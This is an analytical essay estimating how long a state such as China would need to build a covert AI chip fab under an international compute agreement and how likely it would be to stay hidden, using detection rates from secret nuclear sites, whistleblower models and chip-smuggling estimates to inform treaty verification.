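Other states would probably find a secret fab before it delivered its chips. A 7 nm fab with diverted machines would need about four and a half years to deliver 500,000 H100-equivalents (H100e). If other states found it as readily as they have found secret nuclear sites, it would have about a one-in-three chance of staying hidden that long. With home-made scanners, the project would take about eight years, and the chance of staying hidden throughout would fall to about one in seven. A state that can plan ahead would usually do better to hide finished chips before the agreement begins.

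### From the decision to a useful stock

Suppose a country like China builds a fab with 2,000 wafer starts a month, equips it with scanners it already owns, and copies a 7 nm process that its declared fabs run. The stages would fit together roughly as follows.

| Month | Progress |
|---:|---|
| 0 | The government decides to build |
| 6 | Design finished, construction starts |
| 18 | Clean room ready for machines |
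| 33 | At least one machine of every type works |
| 36 | First finished wafers |
| 41 | Enough processors for 100,000 H100e |
| 52 | Enough processors for 500,000 H100e |
| 55 | 500,000 H100e packaged, installed and running |

The schedule assumes that the state prepares its memory, packaging and data centres while it builds the fab. A state that needed only 100,000 H100e would have them running by about month 44. Cutting the target by four fifths saves less than a year because the fab takes three years to build regardless of how many chips the state needs.

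The next table gives the years from the decision until 500,000 H100e are running, for other machines and processes. The longest stage is in brackets, and "construction" includes installing the machines.

| Process and machines | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 nm, diverted EUV | 3 (construction) | 4 (construction) | 7 (construction) |
| 7 nm, diverted DUV | 3.5 (construction) | 4.5 (construction) | 8 (construction) |
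| 7 nm, home-made DUV | 5 (construction) | 8 (construction) | 11 (developing scanners) |
| 5 nm, home-made EUV | 9 (developing scanners) | 12 (developing scanners) | 16 (developing scanners) |
| 14 nm, diverted DUV | 5.5 (production) | 8.5 (production) | 11 (production) |

A fab that uses diverted machines takes two years to build in the low case, three in the middle case and four in the high case. At 5 nm and 7 nm, its engineers copy a working process in the low and middle cases, but in the high case they develop a new one and learn slowly.

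With home-made scanners, construction takes three years in every case. Developing DUV scanners adds six months, two years or four years, depending on the case, and developing EUV scanners adds four, seven or ten years. Engineers can copy a working process only in the low case at 7 nm. In the other cases they have to develop a new one for the unfamiliar scanners, and in the high cases they also learn slowly.

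The low and high cases assume that almost everything goes well or badly at once, so a real project would probably finish somewhere between them.

The 5 nm fab with diverted machines is quickest because each of its wafers provides about twice as much computing power as a 7 nm wafer. But only a state that already has EUV scanners and a 5 nm process could build one, which excludes China.

An older process doesn't save time unless the fab is larger. A 14 nm fab takes about as long to build as a 7 nm one, and at 2,000 wafer starts a month it then needs more than five years to make the chips. At 10,000 starts a month, it could finish four to five years after the decision to build, but the extra wafers, machines and staff could all reveal it.

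### The chance of staying hidden

The simplest model of detection assumes that other states are equally likely to find the fab in any month, however long it has existed. If λ is the rate of discovery per year, the chance that the fab is still hidden after *T* years is

P = e<sup>−λT</sup>

| Years needed | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.5 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3.5 | 70% | 42% | 17% |
| 4.5 | 64% | 32% | 11% |
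| 5 | 61% | 29% | 8% |
| 8 | 45% | 14% | 2% |
| 12 | 30% | 5% | 0.2% |

At a discovery rate of 0.25 per year, a hidden fab has a 22% chance of being found each year and a 29% chance of staying secret for five years.

Home-made machines delay the first chips, and the formula shows that this delay also raises the risk of discovery, because other states have several more years to find the project. An EUV project that takes 12 years would almost certainly be found unless the detection rate were very low. A state might reduce the problem by developing its scanners openly before the agreement and starting the secret part later.

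### Evidence from secret nuclear sites

Nobody has publicly documented a secret AI chip fab, so any estimate of the detection rate has to come from comparable projects. Three secret nuclear sites offer a rough guide, though their dates are approximate, particularly for the start of construction.

| Site | Work began | Discovery | Years hidden | Condition when found |
|---|---|---|---:|---|
| Natanz, Iran | 2000–2001 | August 2002 | 1–2 | Under construction |
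| Fordow, Iran | About 2006, perhaps earlier | September 2009 | 3, perhaps 7 | Not yet enriching uranium |
| Al Kibar, Syria | About 2001 | Early 2007 | 6 | Reactor nearly complete |

If the discovery rate is constant, the best estimate is the number of discoveries divided by the total time the sites stayed hidden. Counting two years for Natanz, three for Fordow and six for Al Kibar, that is 3/11, or about 0.27 a year. With only three cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.06 to 0.66. A 4.5-year project would have a 76% chance of staying hidden at the lowest rate in that interval and a 5% chance at the highest.

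The estimate also depends on which cases are included. Iraq began a secret uranium enrichment programme in about 1982, and inspectors found its main equipment only in 1991, after Iraq had lost the Gulf War and a defector had described the programme. Adding this nine-year case lowers the estimate to 0.20. The table can't include sites that nobody has found. If one such site had stayed secret for 20 years, adding it to the original three cases would lower the estimate to 0.10.

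On the other hand, the table may overstate how long detection takes. It uses the dates when Natanz and Fordow were publicly exposed, but intelligence agencies may have known about them much earlier. American officials said in 2009 that they had been watching Fordow for years. A rival only needs to be confident itself that a fab exists, which could happen before public exposure.

Intelligence agencies seem to have found most of the secret nuclear facilities. Baker looked at the four states where the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. In Iran, North Korea and Syria, the IAEA acted mainly or entirely on tips from national intelligence services. In Iraq, it had special powers after the war. None of the four investigations began mainly with the IAEA's routine procedures, which suggests that a chip agreement would depend heavily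 on what its members' spies and satellites could find.

Inspectors still help once they have a lead. States that accept the IAEA's stronger rules, the Additional Protocol, must give inspectors much wider access, often at 24 hours' notice. Baker found no known major failure under those rules, but they have barely been tested, because no state is known to have tried to build a secret nuclear fuel plant while bound by them.

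### Is a fab easier to find than a centrifuge plant?

A secret fab should be easier to find than a secret centrifuge plant because its machines come from very few suppliers. A state can build centrifuges in many workshops, but one company makes nearly all the world's advanced scanners. The 2015 Iran deal required Iran to get approval through the United Nations for a wide range of nuclear-related imports. A chip agreement could require similar approval for scanners, spare parts and materials, which would make any purchase outside that channel suspicious.

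A fab is easier to pass off as innocent than a nuclear plant. Few states have an innocent reason to hide a uranium enrichment plant, and inspectors can take samples that reveal traces of nuclear material. China has a large chip industry, so a new building with a clean room may look like another ordinary factory. Even an analyst who identified it as a fab might not know what it makes.

Detection requires confidence, not just suspicion, and the IAEA often takes a long time to reach it. According to Baker, the agency reported that for 2021 it was still evaluating whether undeclared nuclear activities existed in 60 of the 132 states that had its stronger rules in force. Most of those states were presumably innocent. A chip inspectorate would also have to clear many ordinary buildings while looking for a secret fab.

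China's EUV project offers some evidence from the chip industry. Reuters exposed the project even though its engineers used false names, according to Semafor's *China advances on its AI 'Manhattan Project'* (2025). The story appeared less than a year after the prototype first produced EUV light. But the prototype was complete by then, and the world had long known that China wanted EUV technology, so the case is better evidence that large technical projects leak than that they leak early.

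A detection rate between 0.15 and 0.5 a year seems reasonable for a secret fab in China under an agreement with good inspections and a full list of scanners. Without them, the rate could easily be 0.1 or lower. These figures are judgements, and three nuclear sites are too little evidence to settle them.

### Whistleblowers

The fab would employ about 850 people, not counting the thousands of builders. Not all of them would know its purpose, but the engineers who matched the chip to the process would.

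If each of *n* people who know about the project has a probability *q* of telling a foreign government in a given year, together they add about *nq* to the annual rate of discovery. For 850 people, that is 0.085 if *q* is one in 10,000 and 0.43 if *q* is one in 2,000. The second figure is higher than the estimate from the nuclear sites. The project's secrecy therefore depends on hundreds of people each being very unlikely to tell.

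Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work well, and think these could verify chip production, among other things. Such programmes have strong precedents and need no new technology, while most of the other methods they discuss need years of research. According to *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), governments in the *AI 2040* scenario offer cash and legal amnesty to people who come forward about missing chips. If such offers raised each employee's annual chance of talking from one in 10,000 to three in 10,000, the chance that all 850 stayed silent for three years would fall from 77% to 47%.

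But an authoritarian state can make talking extremely dangerous for employees and their families. Whistleblowers can also come forward too late. Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear site, gave its secrets to a British newspaper in 1986, more than 20 years after the Dimona reactor started operating.

### Why the rate changes over time

The risk of discovery probably rises most when the fab's machines arrive and experienced engineers leave their old jobs. Before then, a few officials and engineers know about the project in its first months, when there is nothing to photograph. Construction makes the site visible, but it may look ordinary. Once production starts, the fab needs regular deliveries of chemicals and parts, and the number of former employees grows each year. The finished chips also need a data centre, which other states might find even if they missed the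 fab.

If the rate changes from one stage to the next, the chance of staying hidden is

P = e<sup>−(λ<sub>1</sub>t<sub>1</sub> + λ<sub>2</sub>t<sub>2</sub> + …)</sup>

where *t*<sub>1</sub>, *t*<sub>2</sub> and so on are the lengths of the stages. Suppose the rate is 0.1 during six months of design, 0.15 during a year of construction, 0.4 during 18 months of installation and testing, and 0.3 during the final 19 months. The sum in brackets is about 1.3, so the project has a 28% chance of reaching its target in secret. Installation and testing take a third of the time but account for nearly half of the risk. Inspectors with limited resources should therefore concentrate on machines and the people who install them.

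The detection rate can also appear to fall even if it stays the same for any one fab, because some projects are better hidden than others. Suppose a fab's rate is either 0.1 or 0.5 a year, and other states think both equally likely. An eight-year project would have a 45% chance of staying hidden at the lower rate and a 2% chance at the higher one, which averages to about 23%. Using the average rate of 0.3 would wrongly give 9%. A fab that has stayed hidden for eight years almost certainly has the lower rate. Many years without a detection are therefore only weak evidence that no secret fab exists.

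### Responding takes time too

If other states need *R* years to respond once they have found the fab, the chance that it delivers before they can stop it becomes

P = e<sup>−λ(T−R)</sup>

If a secret fab takes 4.5 years to build and the detection rate is 0.25 per year, the chance that it delivers before being stopped is 32% when other parties respond immediately. That chance rises to 42% if they take one year to respond and 54% if they take two. Faster diplomacy can therefore help them as much as better intelligence.

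Responses in the nuclear cases varied widely. Israel bombed Al Kibar about six months after it obtained photographs of the reactor. Iran began enriching uranium at Natanz in 2006, more than three years after the site became public, and at Fordow about two years after that site was exposed. Other states had found both plants in time but couldn't agree on how to stop them. They would probably find it at least as hard to decide to attack a nuclear-armed state like China.

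The response also has to deal with chips that have already left the fab. In the schedule above, the state could have 100,000 H100e running 11 months before it reached 500,000. Destroying the fab at that point would end production but leave those chips in use, possibly in several buildings.

Whether these odds would deter a government depends on what it would gain from success, *G*, and what it would lose from discovery, *L*, through sanctions, military risk and the loss of the agreement. The gamble is worthwhile if *PG* is greater than (1 − *P*)*L*. The gain would have to be about twice the loss with a 32% chance of success, and eight times the loss with an 11% chance. A government that expected only mild penalties, or that believed a rival was about to build a superintelligence, might still take the risk.

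### What researchers expect

Researchers who have studied verification mostly think a chip agreement could work, though they have seldom analysed a secret fab in detail. Baker concluded that, with substantial preparation, states could reduce the foreseeable difficulties of verifying an AI treaty to a level they have managed before in nuclear arms control. One reason is that the supply chain for advanced chips is much more concentrated than the one for nuclear material. But Baker also recommends starting with limited inspections and expanding them, because all the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of weaker ones. A state that began a secret fab in the early years would therefore face weaker inspections.

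Scher and Thiergart are also fairly optimistic. They think states could verify many AI agreements even if they had to do so very soon, as long as governments accepted inspections that revealed a good deal about their data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten go further and judge that nobody could build a covert fab for frontier chips today.

Astral Codex Ten argues that the supply of new chips would be easy to control under Plan A, because only a few factories make them and all are in the United States, China or countries that depend on one of the two. This is a good argument about known factories but a less convincing one about a secret fab, although the same concentration makes it hard to find spare machines and engineers for one.

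The plan's designers worried more about existing chips. The covert project supplement to the AI Futures Project's *Plan A* considers a competent Chinese effort that starts diverting chips a year before the deal. It estimates with 80% confidence that China could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. One of the designers puts the median at roughly 0.5%. When the plan came out, the median estimate was 1.5 million H100e, out of the scenario's much larger future stock. This figure doesn't account for the chance that someone would discover the chips later.

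Whether that is enough to be dangerous depends on how quickly a small project could improve its AI. The AI Futures Project estimates that a tenfold cut in research computing power would slow an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up their own improvement, by a factor of six. The 80% range is 3.5 to 8. If the same relationship holds for larger cuts, a project with *c* times less computing power is slower by a factor of

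6<sup>log<sub>10</sub> c</sup>

In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029 and uses roughly half of them for AI research. A hidden project with 1.5 million H100e would have 1/67 of that research compute and progress about 26 times more slowly. A project with 500,000, the target for the secret fab, would be about 60 times slower. If an open race took a year, as the scenario roughly assumes, either hidden project would take decades.

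That calculation is probably too reassuring. It extrapolates the estimate far beyond a tenfold cut and assumes that the hidden project gets no outside help. Under Plan A, researchers would publish most of their algorithms, so a secret project could use them. Astral Codex Ten reports that the designers themselves estimate more than a decade for a project with 1.5% of the world's chips.

One reader who commented on the plan thought that even this underestimated the danger. If a human brain performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, 1.5 million H100e could in principle run more than a million simulated minds, and produce many more years of thought if they ran fast. Estimates of the brain's computing power differ by several orders of magnitude, and nobody knows how to write such a program. The disagreement is about whether progress depends mainly on having more chips than others. If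 it does, a small secret stock is manageable. But if half a million chips would be enough with a good enough algorithm, a secret stock could still be dangerous even as a small share of the world total.

One of the designers estimates a 20% chance that a covert project would overtake the declared ones, or come close enough to force them to act. The team describes its analysis of covert projects as uncertain and says its members had different intuitions.

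### Hiding finished chips instead

A state that can act before an agreement begins can hide finished chips much more quickly than it can build a fab. Smuggling into China shows that a determined buyer can collect many chips even against the seller's wishes. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in about 160,000 H100e in 2024 and 480,000 in 2025. The 2025 estimate is almost as much computing power as the secret fab would deliver four and a half years after the decision to build it.

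Smuggling chips may also be no more expensive than making them in a secret fab. In the largest American prosecution, employees of the server maker Supermicro allegedly diverted equipment worth $2.5 billion, which Epoch AI converts to about 141,000 H100e. That is around $18,000 per H100e at the manufacturer's price. Smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times as much, or $27,000 to $35,000, which is close to the estimated cost of a chip from the secret fab.

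Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. The first started with chips that prosecutors or journalists said had gone missing, adjusted for cases nobody had noticed, and gave a median of 530,000 H100e. The second multiplied the number of Chinese sellers by their likely sales and gave 700,000. The two results roughly agree, but some of the same shipments may appear in both.

The first method assumes that outsiders have detected about a quarter of all diversion (range 10% to 80%). Epoch AI based this estimate partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, so it isn't an independent measurement. Epoch AI also points out that detecting smuggling is easier than stopping it, because investigators who catch a regular smuggler may learn about years of earlier shipments only after the chips have reached China.

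A smuggler or hoarder can lose part of the stock and keep the rest. If a state hides chips evenly across 20 places and each has a 10% chance of discovery, it should expect to lose only 10% of them. But the chance that at least one place is found is 88%, and one may be enough to prove that the state is cheating. Scattering chips therefore protects the computing power much better than it protects the secret. A state that relies on a single fab could lose both its chip production and its secrecy if that fab is found.

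Tracking every new chip would make smuggling much harder after the agreement began, and owners would also have to account for old chips. Hamamoto reports that in *AI 2040*, companies with more than 0.001% of the world's computing power must do so within a year. Investigators can't trace about 1% of past sales at first, but later find half of those chips in data centres visible from space.

These checks leave only a short period when hiding chips is easy, from just before the agreement through its first months. A state that missed this period would find a secret fab more attractive by comparison.

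### When would a fab still be worth building?

Hidden chips wear out, but a secret fab can keep replacing them. Suppose that when an agreement begins, a state hides 1.5 million H100e and starts building a secret fab, which makes 430,000 H100e a year from the fourth year. Half of the working chips from either source fail every five years.

| Years after the agreement begins | Surviving hidden chips | Working chips from the fab | Chance the fab is still hidden |
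|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 750,000 | 400,000 | 29% |
| 10 | 375,000 | 1,750,000 | 8% |
| 15 | 190,000 | 2,400,000 | 2% |

*The last column assumes a discovery rate of 0.25 a year.*

The fab overtakes the hidden stock after about six years, and after ten it has supplied more than four times as many working chips, but by then it has probably been found. At a discovery rate of 0.1 a year, the fab would have a 37% chance of lasting ten years, which might tempt a patient government. If the state had hidden only 300,000 H100e, the fab would overtake that stock in less than five years.

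The agreement also has to last until the fab delivers, because if it collapses, all sides can use their declared factories openly and a secret fab with 2,000 wafer starts a month hardly matters. One of Plan A's designers estimated a 50% risk of breakdown within ten years, which is about 0.07 a year if the risk is constant. Adding that to a discovery rate of 0.25 a year gives the 4.5-year fab about a 24% chance of delivering while it is still secret and the agreement still holds.

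The output of the declared fabs in the meantime matters at least as much. Under Plan A they would keep making chips, and Hamamoto puts the scenario's total for 2034 at 60 billion H100e. A secret stock of 500,000 H100e would then be less than a thousandth of one per cent. If an agreement instead stopped production at the 20 million H100e of late 2025, the same stock would equal about 2.5% of the original total, and its share would grow as declared chips wore out.

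A secret fab therefore makes most sense for a state that expects a long halt to chip production, has few hidden chips, and already has a 7 nm process and scanners that inspectors aren't tracking. China could meet the last condition if an agreement began without a reliable list of its several hundred DUV machines. If inspectors had such a list, China would have to divert scanners they might notice were missing or make its own. Making its own would add three and a half years, which would cut its chance of staying hidden by more than half.
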